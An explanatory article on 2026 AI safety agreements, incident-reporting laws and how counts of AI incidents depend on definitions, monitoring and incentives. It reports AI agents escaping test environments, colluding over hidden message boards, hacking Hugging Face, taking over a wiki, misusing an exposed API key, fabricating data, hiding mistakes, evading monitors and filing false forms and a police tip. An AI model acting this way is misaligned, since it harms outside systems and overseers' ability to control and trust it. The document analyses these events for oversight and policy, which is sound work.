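# Self-Reported Compliance and Incident Counts in Agreements Among AI Developers

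## The agreements among AI developers and what they report

Self-reported compliance is a company's own account of whether it has kept the terms of an agreement or a law. It came to matter in artificial intelligence during 2026, when six American technology companies signed the same safety commitments at the White House and several industry leaders began to speak in favour of slowing development together. No federal agency supervises the commitments, and there is no signed agreement to slow development. The public relies largely on the companies themselves for information about their conduct.

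Most of the developers in these agreements are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable AI models of the day. Much of the recent worry concerns AI agents, which are models that use software tools and work through long tasks with little human supervision. Developers try out agents in test environments, which are groups of computers that should have no route to other people's systems. Computing power, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, matters to any agreement because it can be measured. An inspector can count chips, meter their electricity and read the logs of what they ran, which is much easier than measuring how safe a model is.

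An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its limits, whether or not anyone broke a rule. A breach occurs when a party fails to do what an agreement or law requires of it. If an agent gets out of its test environment, that is an incident, but its developer may still have kept every promise it made. A developer that promised to hire an auditor by a certain date and didn't has committed a breach, even if its models were involved in no incidents that year.

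Several AI developers reported incidents in the summer of 2026. In July, according to CNA, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Infosecurity Magazine lists four cases in which Anthropic reported that its Claude models had entered outside systems without authorisation, and notes that Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

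### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The text fills a single page. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of it, and its core is four layers of controls and audits:

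1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The named areas are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the controls must also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problem.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
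4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

Trump called the document "morally binding", but according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, it creates no legal requirement, penalty, supervising agency or certification process, and it does not name the auditors. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Two signatories can therefore choose their own auditors and tests and both announce that their controls work, but the announcements may not mean the same thing.

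Reports under the Accord go upward inside the company, from teams and auditors to a board committee. None of the four layers requires a signatory to tell the government, the public or the other five companies about an incident or a lapse. Outsiders may therefore learn nothing of what the board is told, even if the company keeps every term.

The people involved disagreed about how much the agreement had settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the agreement but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for AI safety.

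A timetable came on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the dates from the White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and its independent board committee is to meet and review compliance with the Accord. (The statement lists SpaceX where the Accord had xAI; Elon Musk runs both.)

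The verbs in that statement differ, which could matter in a dispute. The companies "agreed" to the December items and "committed" to the minimum standards, but they only "will aim" to hold the board review. A company whose committee has not met by the end of January has missed a target, but its lawyers could argue that it has not breached any commitment. The dated items are still the easiest part of the arrangement to check, since anyone can ask a company for the name of its auditor, but it is harder to find out whether the auditor saw anything worth auditing.

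### The pacing proposals

The Accord covers controls but not the speed of development. A pacing agreement would go further by limiting how fast developers improve their most capable models.

In July 2026, before their employers put the idea forward, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown (letter reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). In its report on the letter, Fortune (2026) described the practical difficulty as verifying that a slowdown is really happening and holding every company to the same rules at the same time.

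On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned the idea into a plan. He gave two reasons for it. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents, no better behaved, could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, who verify that it keeps its safety commitments and who report incidents.
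2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach terms with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second needs government help because competitors who agree to slow down may violate antitrust law. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported that, for the third, Amodei suggested a speed limit on AI systems improving AI systems. He compared it to the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and described it as right at the edge of what is possible.

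Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all said they agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump dismissed the calls two days after the essay appeared. The executives had endorsed only an essay, which has not yet led to a signed pacing agreement.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) moved from what companies might agree among themselves to what Congress might require. His five headings were risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its successors without human involvement), and pacing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that under these proposals the government could block a model it judged unsafe, companies would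 have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that the proposals had met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Representative Greg Casar, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, thought they fell well short. A more sympathetic critic, thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, backed the call for independently audited risk reports but doubted that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game, an objection that applies to all self-reports.

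Six companies have agreed to the Accord and its dates. Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators and, according to Amodei, has begun working with them. OpenAI has announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluation, as thezvi noted in December. In his commentary on the second essay, thezvi judged that the evaluators' access in practice falls short of an employee's. Steps two and three, all five legislative principles, and the Frontier Act remain proposals. The Frontier Act, a House bill introduced in July, would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend development if a catastrophic risk is imminent.

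Anthropic has also taken one step that looks like pacing. Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Outsiders have little evidence of this besides his word. To distinguish a delay for safety from one caused by late chips, they would need records of how the company used its computing power in those weeks.

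### The demand for immediate disclosure

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy. An incident reported by Anthropic soon tested the group. The company had told the State Department that a test model submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August and one more in May, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* adds that the model also falsely reported a homicide to the Philadelphia police, and that Anthropic detected the incidents in late September.

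The Force responded by demanding that all companies in the industry report such events at once, repair the harm and cooperate with law enforcement. It called this a national security duty, not an option, and warned that the administration would not tolerate late reports or weak remedies. The statement included no penalty for either, and UA.News found no mechanism for monitoring compliance.

Its legal basis is also weak. In mid-September CNA found no broad federal requirement that developers disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, and a task force's statement does not create one by itself. Officials seemed to know this. Scott Kupor, the Force's vice chair, told an interviewer on 12 October that the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", as MeriTalk reported. He suggested audits that would go to company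 boards, with officials keeping the power to verify and enforce. Five days later Clayton said that a timely, comprehensive reporting process was a priority but still in development by the Force, with mandatory reporting under consideration, according to MeriTalk (2026).

Federal guidance of October 2026 has since defined a "control incident" as, roughly, a significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's limits or oversight. The dates published on 3 December concern controls, auditors and boards, but not incident reports. The Force's recommendations to the president are due 120 days after its creation, at the start of February 2027.

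### Reporting duties in state and EU law

State and EU laws impose firmer duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act places similar duties on providers of the largest general-purpose models.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act, Article 55) |
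|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers, to the state Office of Emergency Services | Developers of frontier models, to a state office | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident": death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment |
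| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice gives 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

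The triggers for reporting matter more than the deadlines. California's are narrow, and the visa applications would probably have met none of them, since nobody was hurt and no catastrophic risk arose. Even the Hugging Face attack, in which by Amodei's account no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, would count only if it met the clause on deception. A developer can therefore have many incidents without owing California a report, though it would be in breach if it reported a qualifying incident even one day after the 15-day deadline.

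California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so an incident that the company's own monitoring never finds has no deadline. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum penalty is $300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

Some general laws fill part of the gap. CNA notes that federal rules require a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors. CNA also cites the laws in all 50 states on breaches of personal data and the Federal Trade Commission's power to pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its products are. None of these covers a case in which a company finds alarming behaviour in a test and fixes it before anyone outside notices.

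From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must also publish a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The data will be aggregated and anonymised, so readers will see how many incidents there were but not which developers were involved. This limits the report's use to a party that wants to know whether a particular rival has kept its word.

### Who makes the report

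A report can come from the party itself, from a rival or from an outsider. Anthropic's notice to the State Department was a self-report. The company had the logs and knew more than anyone else about what its model had done, and it chose what to put in the notice.

Developers report publicly on their rivals less often, but Amodei did so in his September essay. He described the conduct of OpenAI's agents at length, drawing on a published investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, to support a policy that would bind OpenAI along with everyone else. He added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. A developer usually sees far less of a rival's incidents than the rival does, and it has a commercial interest in how they are described.

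Outsiders include researchers, auditors, and the people whose systems an agent entered. CNA mentions outside researchers who identified further incidents, which they allege involved agents linked to OpenAI. California's law requires the Office of Emergency Services to take reports from the public as well as from developers. Outsiders often see the damage first but have trouble proving whose agent caused it.

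Any of the three can report an incident or a breach. Evidence of what a system did is enough to show an incident, but showing a breach requires evidence of that or some other fact about the company's conduct, as well as a rule that was in force at the time. The visa applications date from May and August, before the Accord existed, so they could not have breached it. The Accord's first terms with a fixed date fall due on 31 December 2026, and these are the first that a company can plainly breach.

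## What a count of incidents counts

Two developers that report every incident they know of can still publish totals that can't be compared meaningfully. A tally (a published total of incidents or breaches over a stated period) depends on what a company calls an incident, how it divides a long episode into items, how much its monitoring finds and how much its agents ran, as well as on whether it reports honestly. Several of the 2026 incidents could each be given two or three defensible totals.

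### The federal definitions

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out their two new terms:

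- A **control incident** is an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The measures in question are those that define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight, and they may be explicit or implicit.
- A **control near miss** is an event that stopped short of an incident but created a risk of one, either an imminent risk or one that someone could reasonably have foreseen. An agent that finds an open route to the internet and is stopped by luck would probably qualify.

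An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. If an outsider hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it (a prompt injection), the agencies treat what the agent does next as instructed. They apply the same rule to a backdoored model, which someone has deliberately built to misbehave on a secret cue. They reason that an information system is the target in a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source in a control incident.

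The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents before release, and that they ask for voluntary reports of both incidents and near misses. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that near misses are worth collecting because a series of them can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident reveals what failed once.

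Hoefer also notes that a control incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. NIST took a different approach in May 2026, when its *AI incident response sketching problem space* proposed one category for attacks on AI systems and another for "AI-induced" incidents, meaning harm resulting from the use or failure of AI. An agent that escaped its test environment without doing damage could therefore be left out of a count in May but belong in one in October.

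Other bodies still use harm to classify events. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents, hazards and background information. Its entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes the lost data as direct harm to users. *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) covers laboratory findings of deliberate deception, which the monitor filed as background information because nobody had been harmed.

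The federal terms fit Anthropic's visa applications fairly well. According to Hoefer, the company told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer thinks this looks a lot like a control incident. A developer could still dispute the word "significant", since all 20 applications were incomplete.

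The false tip that another Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police is harder to classify. The website's spam filter caught it before any homicide investigator saw it, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). Someone who counts harm would call that a near miss. Under the agencies' terms it is probably a full incident, because their examples of control incidents include unauthorised communication with outside parties.

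Security vendors have criticised the exclusion of adversaries. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga calls it a blind spot for the organisations that agents damage. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays a similar complaint, from an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, that investigators have an agent's credentials, its permissions and a log of its actions, but usually do not know what it intended. Both firms have something to sell, but the practical difficulty is real. Two honest investigators at different companies could read the same log and disagree about whether a line on a web page directed the agent or only influenced it, and one company would then count more incidents than the other.

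### The Hugging Face breach

The July attack on Hugging Face is an easier case. OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on several models with reduced safeguards, chiefly a research model used only internally. OpenAI says the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered third-party systems. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that the agents were trying to improve their performance on the test. The test called for hacking, but nobody had told the agents to hack Hugging Face.

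OpenAI later found that it had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with each other. This explains the behaviour, but a training flaw is hard to call an instruction, so the attack is still a control incident. For Hugging Face it was also an ordinary cybersecurity incident, so adding the totals for control and cybersecurity incidents would count it twice. Legal thresholds also differ. The attack may fall below California's threshold, while the EU's code of practice gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

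Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* recounts that the agents had been leaving each other messages since May, but that the messages came out only in August, in OpenAI's technical report, after the attack was already known. According to that report and Fortune's coverage, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

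*OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) says that OpenAI did not know of the hack until Hugging Face informed it "weeks later", though the dates allow for about one week. Either way, Hugging Face, the victim, knew before OpenAI did. An OpenAI incident count published on 15 July could therefore have omitted, in good faith, the most severe incident the company says it has seen.

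### One incident or seven hundred

METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the Hugging Face attack. The episode could therefore count as one incident or as 700. It could also count as two, if using the message board was itself a failure of control before the attack began.

Under the federal wording, the attack would probably count as one incident, since an occurrence can involve "one or more" agents. That makes sense for someone who wants to repair the controls, because the 700 agents got out through the same gaps. But the attack would then count the same as a single stray agent filling in a web form, and a reader of the tally couldn't tell them apart.

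The visa applications are one incident if we count failures of control and the same gap let the model reach the live form every time. They are two if we count episodes, with one application in May and 19 in August, and 20 if we count forms. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* places both episodes in 2026, but PJ Media dates the 19 applications to August 2025. If PJ Media is right, a count of forms for 2026 should include only one of the 20.

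Anthropic sorted its October disclosures into four types of behaviour, including submitting forms that the model should not have submitted, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. This is a sensible way to explain what went wrong, but a hurried reader could mistake the four types for four incidents.

Counts of the same misconduct can vary widely depending on the unit. Researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a long-dormant German wiki for software developers that OpenAI's agents had taken over. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI calls this "the wiki incident", in the singular. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a UK government evaluation in which the misconduct could be counted as ten test runs or 19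 actions. All of these figures are correct, but the useful unit depends on the reader's purpose. Someone repairing a control needs the number of gaps, while compensating victims requires the number of outside systems the agents entered.

### What monitoring finds

A company can only report what it has found. If every reported event is real, then:

**reported count = true events × detection rate × disclosure rate**

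The detection rate is the share of real events that the company's own monitoring finds, and the disclosure rate is the share of detected events that the company reports. Take two imaginary companies over the same year:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| True events | 40 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 40% |
| Events found | 36 | 40 |
| Disclosure rate | 90% | 50% |
| Events reported | about 32 | 20 |

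B looks safer on the published figures, though it had two and a half times as many events. Suppose B buys better monitoring and its detection rate doubles to 80%, while its agents behave as before and its disclosure rate stays at 50%. It will report 40 events the following year, and a newspaper comparing the two years would say that B's incidents had doubled.

To estimate the real number of events from a tally, an outsider has to divide the tally by both rates. B's original 20 reports, divided by 0.4 and then by 0.5, give 100 events. But an outsider rarely knows either rate. If an outsider knows only that B reports between a fifth and four fifths of its real events, 20 reports could mean anywhere from 25 to 100 events.

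The formula also leaves out false alarms. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns customers that a flag from the company's monitoring tool means only that an agent's actions need review, and that monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. A company that published its raw flags could report more events than it had.

Evidence about real detection rates is thin and mixed. OpenAI missed the message board for weeks, and it concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*). Its monitoring did much better two months after the attack. On 20 September a research model got around network filters, and according to Tom's Hardware an alert went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another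 two and a half hours. Detection evidently varies a great deal with the kind of event and where it happens.

The count also depends on how thoroughly a company looks. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its models' work in July, starting with cybersecurity evaluations and then widening the search to many more tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. In the statement that PJ Media quotes, the company says it looked first for incidents as severe as those it had reported in the summer, found none, and moved on to milder cases. The visa applications and the police tip had already happened by then. Anthropic's tally rose in October because it had searched more thoroughly, and a rival that never reviewed its old transcripts would have had no new incidents to report.

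METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows how misleading incident counts can be. METR had an AI agent search public documents and kept every individual incident described in enough detail. Of these, 21 came from recent Anthropic system cards (the reports that developers publish about new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic had described more of its incidents in print, which doesn't mean that its agents misbehave seven times as often. METR warns that companies may have had much more severe incidents that they did not report or did not catch.

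A company can estimate its detection rate by staging events. The October guidance recommends that operators test their own monitors by attacking them and plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone outside its bounds. If staff stage 50 escapes and the monitors catch 20, the detection rate for that kind of escape is around 40%. The estimate will probably be too high for real agents, which may try things the staff didn't think of.

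### Runs and agent-hours

Even a perfect count is hard to interpret without a denominator, the amount of activity that produced it. This could be the number of test runs or of agent-hours, where one agent-hour is one agent working for one hour. Suppose Company A had 40 events in one million agent-hours and Company B had 100 in four million, or 25 per million. B still did more damage in total, which is what matters to anyone whose systems its agents entered, but its agents misbehaved less often per hour.

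An incident rate can also mislead readers who don't know which test runs it covers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Mills describes, reports that the model tried to escape a sandbox (a closed test environment) in 1.5% of test runs. Anthropic emphasised that these were adversarial experiments in which the task could not be solved without escaping. The figure therefore measures only how often the model tries an illegitimate method when it has no legitimate way to finish its task, and it includes attempts that failed.

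The 1.5% rate is useful for comparing two models on the same test, but it does not predict how the model will behave in normal work, where most tasks have a legitimate solution. Multiplying it by 200,000 ordinary runs gives 3,000 escape attempts, which is not a valid estimate of how many would occur.

Lebanon24 reports that one unnamed developer disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. The rate for the escape attempts was one in 67, roughly 350 times higher. A test designed to tempt an agent into misbehaving will produce far more misbehaviour than a general run of evaluations, and a count of attempts will exceed a count of incidents, so the gap should not be attributed to the quality of the models.

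Exposure can also change within a year. HuffPost Greece reported that Anthropic has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour. In September, OpenAI suspended training and evaluations of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. Both measures should reduce incidents while they last, even if the models behave no better, so a low total for the end of 2026 would be weak evidence of progress in alignment.

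### Six cases and tens of thousands

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Ten days later Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

All six cases involved unreleased research models or training runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*. One model wrote unauthorised instructions into the summaries it keeps of its own work, including some to disregard its constraints. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data. A third model found an exposed API key (a password one program uses to access another) and used it while looking up earnings figures, then made the figures up when it could not find them. Other models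 uploaded data to file-hosting services so they would have something to cite. In the remaining two cases, Martin reports, automated systems improvised ways to communicate with each other.

OpenAI said that the six were an initial set and not a comprehensive account, and that nobody should take them as evidence of how often misalignment occurs, as Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* noted. They differ from the Axios figure in almost every respect that affects a count:

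| | OpenAI's six cases | The figure from Mills |
|---|---|---|
| Whose models | OpenAI's | OpenAI's and Anthropic's |
| What one item is | A report on a type of behaviour, which may cover many instances | An episode in which a model took a problematic step |
| Setting | Training and testing | Internal testing and the real world |
| Tests that try to provoke misbehaviour | Not the focus | Included |
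| How items got in | OpenAI chose and wrote them up | Companies or researchers are investigating them |
| Source | OpenAI, by name | Unnamed people |

Both numbers can therefore be accurate. The altered-summaries case alone covers 27 summaries, so the six cases contain many more than six events. A company that reports by type also has little reason to add an entry when a known behaviour recurs. OpenAI said it did not disclose the wiki takeover partly because it resembled behaviour the company had already reported, and partly because it did not amount to a security incident.

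According to Mother Jones, OpenAI said in September that its agents had interacted in unanticipated ways with several US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, but that it did not consider any of these actions breaches. These actions would be absent from a list of security breaches but could still belong in a list of control incidents.

The larger figure is somewhat uncertain because it rests on anonymous sources and on cases still under investigation, but it is arithmetically plausible. Mills's sources put the number of test runs at hundreds of thousands or more, and 20,000 incidents in 500,000 runs would be a rate of 4%. That is higher than the 1.5% for Opus 5.5, but the Opus rate covers only escape attempts, while the Axios figure also includes website hijacking, improvised message boards, attempts to evade monitors and more. The total could fall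 as investigators dismiss false alarms, though the sources expected it to grow.

### Rules to fix in advance

Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 recommended common formats for incident reports and consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. An agreement that relies on tallies needs both before the first tally appears. Once the numbers are out, each company will know which definition flatters it. The signatories of the White House Accord could write the rules into the minimum internal standards due by 31 January 2027. They would have to settle at least these points:

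1. **What counts.** The federal definition of a control incident is a workable start. Near misses need a separate total, and so do tests that set out to provoke misbehaviour. Actions directed by an adversary should have their own column too. If two companies disagree about a prompt injection, the event then moves from one column to another and doesn't vanish.
2. **What one incident is.** One option is to treat everything that follows from the same failure of control, until the operator fixes it, as a single incident, and to list the agents, actions and outside systems involved. Hugging Face would then be one incident with about 700 agents. The visa applications would be one incident with 20 forms, or two if Anthropic had closed the gap after the first episode and another had opened.
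3. **Which date applies.** Each entry needs the date of the event and the date of discovery. OpenAI described its six cases as behaviour observed in the previous six months, yet Global News reported that the earliest dated from October 2025. Both can be true if OpenAI noticed the behaviour later. Companies should also correct old totals when a new search turns up old events.
4. **How far an investigation has got.** Flags, confirmed incidents and dismissed cases need separate totals, or a company with a large backlog will look either spotless or alarming.
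5. **How the company searched.** A tally should come with a description of which logs the company examined and what share of staged events its monitors caught.
6. **How much the agents ran.** Agent-hours and test runs should accompany every total, with separate figures for agents that had internet access or reduced safeguards. Companies may resist this one, because the figures would give rivals a fair idea of how much computing power they spend on research.

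## Why a company may report too little

Good counting rules don't help when a company leaves an incident out of its count. The company may find the incident and not report it, or it may not look hard enough to find it. Economists modelled both problems in the 1990s, mostly for pollution and safety rules, and their models apply to AI developers with a few changes.

### When it pays to own up

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when someone who has broken a rule will admit it. In their model an authority examines people at random and catches a rule-breaker with probability p. Anyone it catches pays a penalty s. A rule-breaker who comes forward pays a smaller penalty r instead, and the authority doesn't examine them. A party that cares only about its average cost will report if

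**r ≤ p × s**

If the penalty is $1 million and the authority catches one rule-breaker in ten, hiding a breach costs a company $100,000 on average. The company will report the breach if reporting costs it $100,000 or less. A company that dislikes risk would pay somewhat more to avoid the chance of a $1 million penalty.

In this model, the discount doesn't weaken deterrence, because someone deciding whether to break the rule expects to pay $100,000 whether or not they report it. The authority also saves the cost of examining those who come forward. If r were lower than p × s, the authority could examine fewer people and still receive every report, so Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the best discount sets r equal to p × s.

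For an AI developer, p is the chance that someone else will reveal the incident, and it varies widely. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems three days after the attack ended. Agents' messages on a dormant wiki might go unnoticed for much longer.

In the model, a rule-breaker can lose only the penalty. A developer that reports an incident may also lose customers, see its share price fall or end up in court. After the Hugging Face attack, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. CNA notes that if an AI system appeared to commit a crime,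 the US Justice Department could argue that its developer recklessly or knowingly allowed it. The developer's own report might then be the best evidence for that argument.

A simple extension, which is not in Kaplow and Shavell's paper, takes account of these losses. Let L be what a company loses by disclosing an incident, apart from any fine. Let M be what it loses, again apart from the fine, if it hides the incident and outsiders expose it. The company then reports if

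**r + L ≤ p × (s + M)**

Suppose the law waives the fine for companies that report (r = 0), the fine for hiding an incident is $1 million, and L and M are both $50 million. Reporting costs $50 million and exposure costs $51 million, so the company will report only if the chance of exposure is above 98%. If exposure instead costs $200 million because customers and courts punish the cover-up, the company will report if the chance is above about 25%.

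The table gives the chance of exposure at which reporting becomes financially worthwhile, assuming r is zero and L is $50 million. The fines are the maximums under the state and EU laws described earlier. The values of L and M are illustrative.

| Fine for hiding an incident (s) | If exposure costs $50 million (M) | If exposure costs $200 million (M) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California) | 98% | 25% |
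| $3 million (New York, repeat violation) | 94% | 25% |
| $300 million (EU, for a company with $10 billion in revenue) | 14% | 10% |

Fines as small as California's and New York's hardly affect a company's decision whether to report, and neither does waiving them for companies that do. If California fined the company the full $1 million even after it reported, the chance of exposure needed to make reporting worthwhile would rise only from 98% to 100%.

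A heavy penalty for concealment does much more to encourage reporting, because it makes hiding an incident worse for the company without making reporting one worse. A government could raise M without a fine, for example by barring a company from public contracts if it hid a serious incident.

The same penalty can backfire if it also applies to late reports. Suppose the company facing the $300 million fine, with M at $200 million, misses its deadline. If a late report attracts the full fine, reporting now costs $350 million, and the company will report only if exposure is at least 70% likely, compared with 10% before the deadline. The Super Intelligence Force's warning that it would not tolerate late reports could have this effect if the Force ever attaches a large penalty to it. A penalty that grew with each week of delay but stayed well below the penalty for silence would still give a late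 company a reason to report.

### The incentive not to look

Kaplow and Shavell assume that rule-breakers know they have broken a rule. A developer that runs hundreds of thousands of agent tests often doesn't know whether it has, and it may benefit from not knowing.

In the 1990s, the Coors Brewing Company carried out a costly environmental review of its own brewery in Colorado and discovered that spilt beer was giving off harmful and illegal ethanol emissions. It disclosed the results, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines. According to *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000), the state agency would never have known about the emissions if Coors had not investigated.

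Pfaff and Sanchirico model a company that has to investigate a problem before it can fix it. But investigating also makes the regulator more likely to find out about the problem, because an investigation leaves files that a court can demand and employees who can testify.

In a hypothetical example, a hidden fault will do $10 million of harm. Investigating costs $1 million and fixing it costs another $6 million, so society would gain if the company did both. The regulator has a 50% chance of discovering the harm if the company has investigated and a 20% chance if it hasn't. The fine is $20 million, so a company that investigates but doesn't fix the fault expects to pay $10 million, equal to the harm.

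| The company's choice | Expected cost with a $20 million fine for everyone | Expected cost if the fine is $50 million for companies that did not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Don't investigate | $4 million | $10 million |
| Investigate and fix the fault | $7 million | $7 million |
| Investigate but leave the fault | $11 million | $11 million |

If the fine is the same for every company, the company does best by not investigating. The last column applies Pfaff and Sanchirico's benchmark solution, a higher fine for companies that did not investigate. Companies that investigated pay the lower fine whether or not they disclose or fix what they found.

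A regulator can rarely see how hard a company looked for violations, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest basing the fine on something visible, such as how the regulator detected the violation, whether the company disclosed it, or what the company did to correct it. An AI company should report how it searched along with its count, and a regulator could also base the fine on that account.

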